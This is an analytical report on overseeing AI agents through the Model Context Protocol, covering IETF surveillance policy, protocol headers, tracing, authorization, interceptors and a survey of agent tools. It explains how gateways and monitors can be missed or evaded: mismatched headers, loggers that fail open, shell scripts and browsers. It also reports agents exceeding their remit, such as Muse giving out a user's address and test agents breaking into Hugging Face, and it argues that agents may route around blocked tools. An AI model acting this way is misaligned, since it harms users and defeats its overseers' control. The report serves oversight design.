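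In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It reasoned that laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to implement them. It also argued that a wiretap has to work without alerting the sender, so a system with one can provide privacy only while nobody uses the wiretap. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the participants couldn't know who else had received the keys. A wiretap function also makes the system more complex, which tends to create security flaws, and somebody has to guard access to it. The function therefore makes even people who aren't being tapped less secure.

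The IETF also doubted that the feature would achieve much, because police could already tap unencrypted traffic with existing tools and a competent target could encrypt. It took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because its members didn't agree. But it observed that people tend to use an effective tool for other purposes too, whatever its designers intended. *IETF Descent Into the Political Rabbit Hole* (CircleID, 2016) dismissed the policy as an activist manifesto that disregarded legal and business requirements.

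The policy leaves more room for oversight than its conclusion suggests. It counts something as wiretapping only if neither the sender nor any recipient knows about the third party, the sender expects confidentiality, and the third party is targeting one of them. So a recipient who passes on a private email isn't wiretapping, and a payment service that passed a shop's refund calls to a regulator wouldn't be either. The objection about complexity would still apply to a protocol feature for passing on those calls.

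### Monitoring everyone

Random monitoring of a large population also fell outside the definition, unless someone then searched the results for particular people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the NSA was monitoring the internet. The IETF discussed mass surveillance at its November meeting that year, and *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) records the IETF's consensus.

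The IETF uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement. Recording the timing and size of messages can be an attack even if nobody reads them. The monitor's motive doesn't matter, because spies, advertisers and criminals can all use the same techniques, and a protocol can't block the worst of them while allowing benevolent monitoring. The IETF therefore wants designers to make mass monitoring much harder, or infeasible, where they can.

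The difficult part for MCP is consent. A shop that sends its calls through a gateway has agreed to let the gateway read them, but a customer whose address appears in those calls may never have heard of the gateway.

Farrell and Tschofenig accept some monitoring. Spam filters have to read mail, and both authors consider it unacceptable to make networks unmanageable for the sake of privacy. They count some monitoring as a defence, such as certificate transparency, which publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity so that anyone can look for fraudulent ones. They expected a balance to emerge from real cases. One such case was the later dispute over whether companies could keep decrypting their own traffic under TLS 1.3, a new version of the web's main encryption protocol. They also warned that architectural decisions are very hard to revisit late, a point that supporters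 of built-in oversight use to argue for the opposite design.

### Putting users first

In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board extended the argument beyond surveillance. *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, RFC 8890) starts from the premise that technical standards make some uses of the internet easier and others harder, so they have political effects even when engineers think their decisions are purely technical. The board concludes that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties.

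End users here are human beings, including people who don't use the system themselves, such as someone in a photograph the software processes. In the refund example, they include the customer with the broken coffee machine. The principle could therefore support oversight of the shop, since the customer's interests would count for more than the shop's wish to keep its logs private.

But Nottingham also rejects changes that help users in one country and may harm users elsewhere. He argues that designers should plan for the worst environment, because "if a user can be harmed, they probably will be, somewhere." A feature of MCP would reach every country where people use the protocol, so the same records could go to a consumer regulator in one country and to the secret police in another.

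Nottingham leaves each working group to decide what counts as harm to users, and adds that asserting harm isn't enough. The main example of a design that helps users is the web browser, which stands between the user and a website, runs the site's code in a sandbox, and is fairly easy to replace with another browser. An agent's host could similarly protect its user from tool servers. It would also have more power over the user than a browser does, because the model inside it selects the agent's actions.

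None of these documents binds MCP, since the IETF doesn't write it.

### Companies in the middle

A government that can pressure the companies running the network may not need a wiretap in the protocol. *Five Destabilizing Trends in Internet Governance* (DeNardis, 2015) describes how governments have used the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, for censorship, surveillance and copyright enforcement. Engineers built the system to help people find things online, but almost everything on the internet depends on it, and its hierarchical design creates a chokepoint for blocking sites or monitoring requests. DeNardis concludes that such control points are political as well as technical, because decisions made there affect privacy and freedom of expression. A registry of MCP servers could be used in the same ways if most hosts came to rely on it.

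In January 2012, mass online protests defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have exposed websites with infringing content to total shutdown. Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016), which draws on 90 interviews, shows that much of the bill took effect anyway because large internet companies informally agreed with officials and rights holders to police trademark and copyright infringement.

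In a review of *Chokepoints*, Bannerman (2019) counts eight of these agreements, none of which went through a legislature. Google began to demote infringing sites in its search results, and payment companies cut off sites accused of selling fakes. The marketplaces eBay and Taobao agreed to faster takedowns, though they couldn't always tell counterfeits from genuine goods. Many of the companies were reluctant at first but gave in to threats of legal action. In the chapter *Internet Firms as Global Regulators*, Tusikov concludes that US, British and European Commission officials played a central role in pressuring them.

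The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, makes a related argument about speech. In 2022, EFF and a coalition of 56 organisations called on web hosts, domain registrars and other infrastructure companies to avoid policing content except in rare cases. Their statement, Protect the Stack, points out that a social network can remove one post, but a web host can often only cut off the whole site. The people affected may be unable to appeal because they never learn which company blocked them. One intervention also leads to demands for more. After Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped a neo-Nazi site, it reported a dramatic increase in requests from authoritarian governments to drop human rights organisations.

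Overly broad blocking is less of a concern for tool calls, because a gateway can refuse one refund without affecting the shop's other business. Lack of notice may be a greater concern, because only the agent receives the refusal, and it may not tell the customer who refused or why.

### Agents that see everything

An agent's tool calls can reveal far more about a person than a list of websites. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message saying that Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. A check on outgoing messages might have prevented this, but it would have had to read Robb's address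 and those of many people whose agents were working properly.

Udbhav Tiwari and Meredith Whittaker, of the encrypted messaging app Signal, worry most about agents inside operating systems and browsers. An agent that can see the screen can read a message before Signal encrypts it or after it is decrypted. In their December 2025 talk, *AI Agent, AI Spy*, they warn that a single breach could then expose someone's messages, health data and finances together. They want developers to be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out by default. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* notes that avoiding agents oneself isn't enough, because a friend's agent can read the same conversation.

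The worry extends to governments. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), EFF's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, argued that many privacy protections used to rely on the high cost of following anyone, and that AI can now cheaply combine scattered data into an intimate portrait of a person's life. The testimony didn't discuss records of tool calls, but a central store of them would be very useful for building such a portrait. In March, the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) began a campaign that linked agents to federal pressure on AI companies to conduct surveillance. Its open letter, *AI SNITCHES*, demands that only the user have access to data given to an agent, and that the data be immune from subpoena.

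*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, warns that MCP concentrates control over how agents connect and could recreate the chokepoints it was supposed to remove. The concern is partly about market power, since people will hesitate to leave an assistant that has learned their preferences over several years. The brief attributes much of this memory to MCP, which seems to overstate the protocol's role. The host determines what the assistant remembers, so the power would lie mainly with whoever runs the host.

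### Control that arises anyway

Most of these complaints about agents concern the host and the operating system, whose access doesn't depend on an oversight feature in MCP. Keeping oversight out of the protocol leaves that access in place, and the companies that run the host and the operating system answer mainly to their own policies and any general law that applies.

The IETF saw this difficulty before it adopted its wiretapping policy. *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, the message that opened the discussion, included the question of whether the IETF should build such functions itself if others would build them anyway, so that it could make them as secure as possible and, where regulations allowed, ensure a reliable audit.

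The IETF declined, and the network equipment company Cisco designed its own system for lawful interception. The design appeared as an RFC in October 2004, with a note in which the IETF's leadership explained that such architectures are vendor-specific and not a topic for IETF standards. Fred Baker, who had signed the wiretapping policy as chair of the IETF, wrote the RFC with two co-authors. When somebody on a network operators' mailing list recommended the policy a year later, Baker (2005) replied with a link to the Cisco design. This was consistent with the policy, which had asked anyone who built such mechanisms to publish them.

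Companies already route their agents' calls through private gateways, and a government that wants influence over agents could approach the largest hosts informally, as officials did with Google and eBay. If the government issued a public rule instead, outsiders would at least know what it had asked for, and a court could review the rule.

But this reply doesn't show that building a shared point of control would be better. An interception feature in an IETF standard could have spread to every product that followed it, whereas Cisco's design committed only Cisco. A company that distrusts its gateway can switch to another, but it couldn't easily escape a feature that every MCP host had to support. Public rules wouldn't stop officials from also applying private pressure. Farrell and Tschofenig hoped protocol design would make mass monitoring more expensive and harder to hide, though they never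 expected it to prevent such monitoring. That can be worthwhile even if some companies still gain a position of control.

### Objections that design can meet

Some critics object to any outside access to what agents do, and others object to access without rules or recourse. Better design can do much more to address the second objection.

| Objection | Who raises it | Can rules and design meet it? |
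|---|---|---|
| Officials and companies make the arrangements in private | Tusikov | Largely, by publishing the agreements and how companies apply them |
| People get no notice and can't appeal | Protect the Stack | Largely, though fraud investigators may need to delay the notice |
| Secret access makes everyone less secure | IETF | Partly; disclosure ends the secrecy, but the extra complexity remains |
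| The same mechanism works for any government | Farrell and Tschofenig | Only by collecting less |
| Nobody but the user should have the data | Fight for the Future | No, if oversight means reading that data |

Several critics of private control want more accountability. Tusikov calls for transparency about the informal agreements and for stronger digital rights laws. In another post on infrastructure, EFF says its real concern is companies that force someone offline "with little or no recourse." Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit*, written after OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, asks who is accountable when an agent finds an unintended route to its goal.

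A scheme could satisfy these critics by leaving refund records with the shop and the payment service. A regulator would need a specific complaint or a court order to see them, the companies would log each request, and the affected customers would eventually hear about it. New America suggests cryptographically signed logs of agents' actions, with permission checks in many places instead of a central chokepoint. Such a design would suit audits much better than live monitoring or enforcement, because the regulator would see no records until it asked for them.

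That still wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no court should be able to order the records. But even Fight for the Future wants independent, privacy-preserving audits of agents, and some audits don't need data from real users. A regulator could pose as a customer, buy a coffee machine, report it broken and see whether the shop's agent stalls the refund. If the shop couldn't recognise the test, the regulator would learn something about the shop without reading anyone else's messages.

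## What the protocol shows to someone in the middle of a call

How much of a tool call a gateway can read depends on how the protocol lays out the message, and MCP's layout changed in 2026. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). The maintainers designed the July version to let remote servers run on ordinary web infrastructure, where any copy of a server can answer any request. Most of the changes that affect oversight are side effects of that goal.

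### The same refund, before and after

Under the November 2025 version, a client began with an `initialize` message that gave its name, version and capabilities. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client then attached to every later request. A call to the shop's refund tool looked like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
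Mcp-Session-Id: 5d20c7e1-8b44-4c19

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "A-1042",
      "amount_usd": 400,
      "reason": "arrived broken"
    }
  }
}
```

Under the July 2026 version, the client can send the call without any introduction:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
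Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "A-1042",
      "amount_usd": 400,
      "reason": "arrived broken"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
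        "name": "ShopSupport",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e09b2d4f84a6391ab5520ce7f3d18-a31f6c02b97de845-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The headers are above the gap, and the JSON body is below it. Both examples leave out a few routine headers. Model Context Protocol (2026) showed a similar pair side by side when it published the release candidate in May, and the final text kept the new layout.

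### Calls without a session

Removing sessions makes each call easier to read on its own but harder to connect to other calls. Suppose the agent splits a refund in two to stay under the 300-dollar limit. Previously, both requests could carry the same session ID, so a gateway could link them. Now the gateway has to use something else, such as the order number in the body.

Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out in *Governance as Infrastructure*, a paper for the AAIF, that many systems relied on the session to track who was calling, what the caller was allowed to do and which calls belonged to one task. They warn that a company that doesn't replace the session may end up with requests spread over many copies of a server and no single place that shows who did what.

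The recommended replacement is a handle, an identifier that a tool creates and the model passes back in later calls. For example, the refund server could issue a case number when the agent opens a complaint and require it with every refund. A gateway that reads the body can then follow the case from call to call, which it couldn't do when only the server held this information. But the model can see the handle too, so instructions planted in a customer's message might get the agent to reveal or reuse it. In *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, Körbächer (2026) therefore recommends that servers check on every call that the caller is entitled to the handle.

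Confirmations also work differently. If the refund server requires someone to approve the 400 dollars, it returns a request for input, and the client sends the whole call again with the answer attached. A gateway that counts calls by their headers will therefore count two calls for one refund. The server can request input only while handling a client's request, so every request for input results from something the agent or its user started.

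The answer also doesn't prove that a person gave it, since the host could have filled it in. According to the Model Context Protocol's November 2026 roadmap, a way to distinguish clients with a person present from agents running alone is under discussion but isn't among the planned deliverables.

### Headers that name the tool

Before July, every request to a remote server went to the same web address, whether the agent asked for a list of tools or a transfer of money. According to *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the gateway maker Tigera, gateways had to hold each request and parse the JSON in its body to determine what the agent was asking for, and simpler equipment that reads only headers couldn't determine this.

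The `Mcp-Method` header now gives the type of operation, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the final text on remote calls, requires both in a tool call. A shop can therefore use ordinary web equipment to limit its agent to ten refund calls an hour, or to block the refund tool entirely. Körbächer writes that security teams used to ask for rules like these and mostly didn't get them, because inspecting the body of every request was too expensive and fragile.

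The arguments stay in the body unless the tool server's developer marks one, which the client must then copy into a header. In the specification's example, a tool called `execute_sql` runs database queries, and its developer has marked the region but not the query. Someone reading the headers learns that the agent ran a query in `us-west1`, but not that the query was `SELECT * FROM users`, which fetches the whole user table. The same problem affects Stripe's general-purpose `stripe_api_write`.

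The developer of the refund server could mark the amount if it is a whole number, since the mechanism doesn't allow decimals. A gateway could then refuse anything over 300 dollars without opening the body. But only the developer can decide this, not a regulator or a gateway operator. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers also advises against marking passwords, keys or personal information, because network equipment and its logs will hold whatever the header contains.

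TLS encrypts headers along with the body, so a stranger on the network can't read either. The shop's gateway can read the headers only because it is at one end of an encrypted connection.

Local servers don't use these headers. The Model Context Protocol puts all protocol metadata in the message body, and the remote transport adds the headers as copies. The maintainers now want local programs to use the same web format, which would save developers from supporting two transports. It would also let one monitoring program read both local and remote calls, but somebody would still have to install that program on the machine.

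Another planned feature would reduce what a gateway can see. Under a draft extension for large files, which the Model Context Protocol project described in November, the client calls the tool with only details such as the file's type and size, then sends the contents directly to storage. If the shop's agent saved its customer list to an outside service this way, a gateway on the MCP route would see that the agent was sending a spreadsheet of a certain size, but not the customers' names. A tool can require a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents. An investigator who later obtained a file could use the digest to confirm that it was the one the agent sent. The maintainers expect to finish the extension before the end of 2026.

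### When the header and the body disagree

A dishonest client could write `lookup_order` in the header and `create_refund` in the body. The gateway would let the harmless-looking call through, and the server would issue the refund. To prevent this, the July version requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ.

This makes headers more reliable for refusing calls than for allowing them. If the header names a forbidden tool, the gateway can safely refuse the call, because either the body names the same tool or the server would reject the mismatch. If the header names a permitted tool, the gateway depends on the server to check that the body matches. Tigera therefore recommends that gateways still read the body before allowing sensitive operations. The proposal for the headers goes further and forbids treating copied arguments as trusted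 input for security decisions, because a manipulated model may have chosen them.

Older software leaves another gap. A client that declares the November 2025 version can add the new headers, but the server doesn't have to check them. The specification recommends that gateways check the declared version and reject older requests, while Körbächer suggests sending those requests to a gateway that reads bodies instead. Companies will need an arrangement like these for a while. Anthropic, for instance, was still adding support for the new version across its Claude products on the day the version was released.

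Small details can also cause a filter or monitor to miss things. Clients have to encode header values that contain characters outside basic English text, so a rule that matches "São Paulo" will miss it unless the gateway decodes the value first. The error number for a mismatch changed from -32001 in the original proposal to -32020 in the final text. Nwodo and Garg advise treating each mismatch as a possible attack, but a monitor that checks only for the old number would not detect mismatches reported under the new one.

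Even a perfect comparison of the header and the body proves only that they match. If the shop's developer named a tool `lookup_order` but wrote it to issue refunds, the two would match and mislead readers about what the tool does.

### Linking calls and recording them

The long code after `traceparent` in the July request is a trace identifier. The host creates it when it starts work on the customer's complaint and includes it in each tool call. The refund server can pass the identifier on to the payment service, and each system stores it with its records. Someone with access to those records can put the steps in order, from the customer's message to the refund.

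Developers of monitoring tools had already been adding identifiers to calls to trace them, but the fields had no fixed names, so the trail could break when a call reached another company's software. The protocol's July revision set the names, but only as a convention, so a client that leaves the identifier out still conforms.

For an outside investigator, this may be the most useful change in the revision, because it can connect the records of two independent companies. A regulator could ask the shop and the payment service each for a month of refund records and match them by identifier. A refund that appears in the payment service's records but not in the shop's would need an explanation. This works only if the payment service keeps the identifier and the shop uses it honestly. The shop could start a new trace for every call, and the servers would have no way to detect this.

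A trace is also a poor substitute for a full record. Nwodo and Garg note that companies usually keep only a sample of traces, and only briefly, and that each entry covers the timing and structure of the work. They want a separate, lasting record of every call, with at least:

- the person, agent and program behind the call, and who was acting for whom
- the server, tool and arguments, with sensitive details removed
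- any handles, and whether the caller was entitled to them
- the decision to allow or refuse, and the rule behind it
- the data the call touched
- the result and the trace identifier

A gateway has to record its own refusals, because a call it blocks never reaches the tool server's log. MCP doesn't require anyone to keep such a record, and an outsider might not be able to trust one.

The protocol itself provides much less information about the caller. The Model Context Protocol release announcement lists "client identity" among the things each request carries. Under the final list of changes, clients must state their protocol version and capabilities, but the specification only recommends that they identify themselves. They do so with a name and version, such as ShopSupport 1.0, which nobody verifies. This could help a payment service count which applications its customers use or spot an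 outdated one, but it doesn't identify the shop, the model or the particular agent.

The logging feature that the revision deprecated lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client during a call, and a gateway between them can read those messages too. Servers may now send them only if the client requests them for that call, and the feature could be removed as early as the September 2027 release. When developers switch to OpenTelemetry, the diagnostics will go straight to a monitoring system the operator chooses, so gateways will lose a little evidence. The change will barely affect regulators, because the feature never sent anything to outsiders or required servers to log their actions.

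### Authorization as a second place to refuse

A remote server can refuse any client that lacks a valid access token, which works like a temporary pass. MCP uses OAuth to issue these tokens. When a client without one contacts the refund server, the server points it to an authorization server. A person signs in there through a browser and agrees to certain permissions, such as looking up orders but not refunding them. The client receives a token and includes it in every later request. The refund server has to check that the token was issued for it, so a token from another service won't work.

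The authorization server receives far less information about the refund than a gateway does. It can identify who requested access to which server and when, but not whether the agent refunded 40 dollars or 400. But a client needs the token even when it bypasses the gateway and contacts the tool server directly. Withdrawing the token therefore blocks that route, though it doesn't stop an agent from working through a logged-in browser.

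A withdrawn token may also keep working for a while. Checking every token with the authorization server on every call is slow, so a tool server may store the result and reuse it. Körbächer gives the example of a server that stores it for 60 seconds, during which a withdrawn token still works. An agent that issues a refund every second could issue up to 60 more in that time.

Large companies can make these decisions centrally through an official extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It lets a company's identity provider, the service staff already use to sign in to work software, control which MCP servers each person's agents may reach. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes a version that WorkOS sells, in which someone signed in to one application can connect to another application's MCP server without a separate consent screen. An administrator can then cut off a dangerous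 server for the whole staff at once.

But according to the November roadmap, MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly a program running in the cloud for someone who isn't there. Developers often get around this by giving the program a long-lived key. Nwodo and Garg consider using one shared key for every call the worst habit, because it hides which person and which agent are responsible. If all the shop's refunds use the same key, the payment service can tell that the shop made them but not which of its agents did.

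The maintainers plan to form a working group on this problem. They want agents to have their own identities or to carry a user's delegated authority, and they want a sub-agent to receive less authority than the agent that created it. They also plan to finish a method that ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it.

### Interceptors

The headers help a gateway sort calls, but MCP has no standard way to ask an outside program whether a call should go ahead. Each company builds its own checks, using a gateway or extra code in its servers, and a check written for one system rarely works in another. SEP-1763, a proposal from November 2025, would add interceptors, which are checks that clients and servers could find and run through the protocol.

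Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* set up a working group in April 2026, with leads from the financial data company Bloomberg and the Danish bank Saxo Bank. The charter describes two types of interceptor. A validator inspects a message and passes or fails it. For example, it could fail any refund over 300 dollars or any request for a customer's bank details. A mutator changes the message, for instance by replacing a phone number with a placeholder.

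In the version WorkOS describes, the sender runs mutators before validators, so the last check covers exactly what will be sent. The receiver runs validators first because it shouldn't process unchecked data. The sender's order protects the customer's phone number, but a validator that also keeps a log for investigators would record only the placeholder.

In April, *Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) proposed an audit mode for both validators and mutators. In this mode, a validator lets the refund through but records that it would have blocked it, and a mutator works out the change without making it. A company can run a new rule in audit mode for a few weeks, see how many legitimate refunds it would have stopped, and then switch it on by changing one setting.

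The audit mode replaced a third type of interceptor, the observer, which only recorded what passed. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen, one of the group's leads, wanted to keep the observer, arguing that it only receives data, while a validator's result is supposed to matter. Degiorgio replied that OpenTelemetry was already becoming the standard for observation and that MCP shouldn't create a competing one. As with the logging feature, the proposal would leave record-keeping to tools outside the protocol.

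Another setting determines whether a call stops (fails closed) or continues unchecked (fails open) when an interceptor crashes or takes too long. The April revision makes failing closed the default, but its example of an audit logger fails open. That suits a shop that doesn't want a broken logger to hold up refunds, but it would worry an auditor, because anyone who can crash the logger can then act without leaving an entry. WorkOS reports that one developer in the discussion thought a system that fails open but still produces logs might be worse than no control, since its records look complete.

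Developers also disagree about whether to hide dangerous tools or to check each call. If an interceptor removes the refund tool from the list that the model receives, an attacker can't easily persuade the model to use it. But the shop's agent needs that tool to handle honest claims, and only a check on each call can distinguish a 40-dollar refund from a 4,000-dollar one.

Interceptors could inspect more than a gateway does. The charter covers the model's own outputs as well as MCP messages, so an interceptor inside the host could compare a refund with the conversation that led to it. An interceptor can also run as a remote service, so an independent auditor could operate one. But under the April revision, client-side software selects which interceptors to call and in what order, so a shop could leave out the auditor's interceptor.

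None of this is part of the protocol yet. The charter listed the proposal as a draft in April, and WorkOS still described it that way in July. It isn't in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) index of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October, or among the deliverables in the November roadmap. The roadmap doesn't rule out unlisted work, but proposals outside its priorities will wait longer for review. MCP's security group counts on interceptors for enforcement, but companies still have to build their own checks.

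### Who could use this information

For the refund on a remote server, the views compare as follows. The gateway here belongs to the shop and can decrypt the traffic.

| | Network observer | Gateway | Tool server | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | No | Yes, from the header | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | No | Yes, if it reads the body or the server copies the amount into a header | Yes | Yes |
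| User identity | At most the shop's network address | The account behind the token, if it can look that up; the customer only through the order number | The same, plus anything in the shop's order records | The shop's account, and whatever the customer wrote |
| Agent's reasons | No | Only the words "arrived broken" | Only the words "arrived broken" | The conversation and any reasoning the model produced |
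| Outcome | No | The server's reply | The payment service's answer | The server's reply, once the host passes it on |

MCP has no field for the agent's reasons. "Arrived broken" is an argument this tool takes, and the model could write it whether or not the customer had said so. If there is a separate provider, it has the best view of why the agent acted.

The headers, the check for mismatches and the audit mode mainly help the operator, because the shop decides whether to install a gateway and who may read its logs. A law could give a regulator access to those logs, but comparing shops would still be difficult because each developer chooses the tool's name, and MCP fixes only where that name goes. One shop's refunds would appear under `create_refund` and another's under `stripe_api_write`, where they would be mixed with invoices and cancellations.

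Trace identifiers and access tokens could be more useful to outsiders, because they involve a second company. Stripe can reject a token or revoke a key without the shop's consent, and a regulator with the legal power could order it to do so. The regulator could also ask Stripe for records to compare with the shop's.

An auditor's interceptor would be much more useful if the payment service required it. According to WorkOS, the original proposal reserved a field for a signature that could one day prove that a validator had checked a message. If Stripe refused large refunds that lacked the auditor's signature, the shop couldn't make those refunds through Stripe without the auditor's check.

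## How much of what agents do goes through the protocol

Headers, tokens and signatures can only help with actions that go through MCP, and agents have several ways to act without it. No published count covers everything agents do, so the share that goes through MCP is unknown. The closest substitute is Stein's survey, which shows which MCP tools exist and how often people install them.

### Counting public tools

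Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but built the survey from public sources. Developers usually publish MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub or in a registry, with a description of each tool. Stein searched GitHub and the registry Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that weren't really servers or listed no clear tools, 19,388 servers remained, offering 177,436 tools. MCP made the survey much easier by giving Stein a common label to search for and a common unit to count.

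A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by sending an email or moving money. The model also labelled each server as narrow or general-purpose. To check the tool labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 percent of the time. Six experts checked the server labels and agreed 72 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.7 for the tool labels and only 0.3 for the server labels.

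To estimate use, Stein counted downloads from npm and from PyPI, a similar registry.

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Monthly downloads | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |

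The rise in action tools came mostly from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. People were installing general-purpose servers more, while their share of all published servers stayed at about 21 percent throughout.

This makes it harder to oversee agents through MCP. A gateway in front of a browser tool receives clicks and keystrokes, from which an overseer has to infer that the agent issued a refund. More agent activity could go through the protocol while less of it is readable. But the increase from 41 to 50 percent is the less well supported of the two trends, because it relies on the less reliable labels. Each label applies to a whole server, so mislabeling one very popular server could noticeably change the result.

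The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold in 13 months, roughly in line with the number of public tools of all kinds, which grew about 36-fold. Stein was more concerned that many of the new payment tools let agents pay in cryptocurrency, where transfers are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

The monitoring is part of a continuing collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England. Stein recommends counting tools early on, when a regulator doesn't yet know which uses of agents matter. The regulator can then ask particular companies for interviews and usage data. Public tools can also give some advance notice of features that AI companies later add to their products. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar connector to its chat application and eight months before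 OpenAI did.

An open standard has already let third parties monitor agents' tools to some extent, but not what agents do with them. The Bank can tell from the count that agents have more ways to pay, but not whether any agent has paid.

### From downloads to actions

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth. Download figures also count installations rather than tool calls. A developer might call a server ten thousand times after installing it once, and a company that starts a fresh virtual machine for every task might reinstall the server each time but hardly use it.

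The survey also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server has one tool for looking up orders and three for changing them. A shop that installs it only to look up orders would still add three action uses and one perception use. The 65 percent figure therefore describes what installed tools allow agents to do, and the share of actual calls that change something could be quite different.

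The download data leaves out some of the most important tools, including servers that run remotely, like the one Stripe now offers for refunds, and the ready-made connectors inside applications such as Claude and ChatGPT. The survey also leaves out companies' private tools and other standards such as the Agent Payments Protocol. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's own usage counts, which include remote servers. Software tools made up 90 percent of downloads but 80 percent of uses on Smithery, so the download data somewhat overrepresents programmers. The data also ends in February 2026, before the July revision made remote servers easier to run.

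Servers published by registered companies offer less than 5 percent of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, which gives some support to the view that a regulator could concentrate on a few large services. But one of these servers is Microsoft's Playwright server, which agents use to visit websites that Microsoft doesn't own.

### Other ways to issue a refund

The survey can't measure what agents do without MCP. In *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does*, Fishner describes ten minutes of a coding agent's work, during which it contacts outside services three times without making an MCP call. The agent uses a command-line program, sends a request directly to a service's programming interface, then writes and runs a short script.

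The host may record all three as uses of the same tool, a shell, which runs whatever command the agent types. A log of tool names would show only that the agent ran a command. A script can also bundle many actions, so one log entry could represent fifty refunds.

An agent that works through a browser uses websites built for people. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the model receives the page's contents and returns instructions, such as which button to click. If the agent shares the user's browser session, the site treats it as the user, and the site's owner doesn't have to offer anything for agents or even know that an agent is there.

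For the shop's refund, the routes compare like this:

| How the agent issues the refund | What an MCP gateway receives | What the payment service receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tool on a remote MCP server | The call and its arguments | A refund request |
| Tool on a local MCP server | The call, if the shop runs a gateway on that machine | A refund request |
| Command-line program or direct request | Nothing | A refund request |
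| Script the agent wrote | Nothing | Each refund request in turn |
| Browser logged in as a member of staff | Nothing, or clicks if the browser is itself an MCP tool | What looks like a person pressing the refund button |

The payment service receives the refund in every row, so it has much better coverage of refunds than any gateway. But it may not be able to tell that an agent was responsible, and it learns nothing about what the same agent does elsewhere.

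Fishner also argues that agents bypass MCP when it matters most. An agent is supposed to finish its task, so if the refund server is down or refuses a call, the agent may look for another way to do it. This is plausible, and would mean that a gateway's coverage is worst just after it has blocked something. But Fishner gives no figures, and sells a product that checks traffic at the network level.

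### The argument over command-line programs

During 2026, developers argued about whether agents need MCP. Many language models can already use common command-line programs. Fishner quotes Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, as saying that agents are much better at using these programs than at using MCP.

Poehnelt, in *The MCP Abstraction Tax*, illustrates the complaint in more detail with a large system for managing customer records. The developer of an MCP server for it can offer a few simple tools, such as one that updates a sales record. These are easy for a model to use, but they can't express a request to change 50 records, recalculate revenue for each and reassign the related tasks. If the developer instead offers every function of the system, the descriptions fill much of the text the model can consider at once. A command-line program with over 700 commands avoids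 this problem, because the agent can look up the instructions for one command when it needs them.

Poehnelt thinks each approach suits some purposes. Long tool lists are already becoming less of a burden, because some hosts now search for relevant tools instead of loading them all, and FastMCP has added a way for servers to reveal tools in stages.

The other half of the complaint, that narrow tools limit the agent, is harder to fix without making oversight worse. A tool that can only refund one order is easy to read and restrict because it does so little. Stripe's `stripe_api_write` gives the agent more flexibility but is harder to read and restrict. A shop's developers will often prefer the flexible tool, especially if it is a regulator who wants readable calls.

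Some developers value MCP mainly for how it handles credentials. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a comment by Sean Lynch that the protocol's real advantage over command-line programs is that it can keep sign-in away from the model. Lynch suggested that MCP might ideally be a gateway that only handles authorization for a service's existing interface. Such a gateway could carry a larger share of agents' requests, but overseers would lose the common format because each request would arrive in the service's own.

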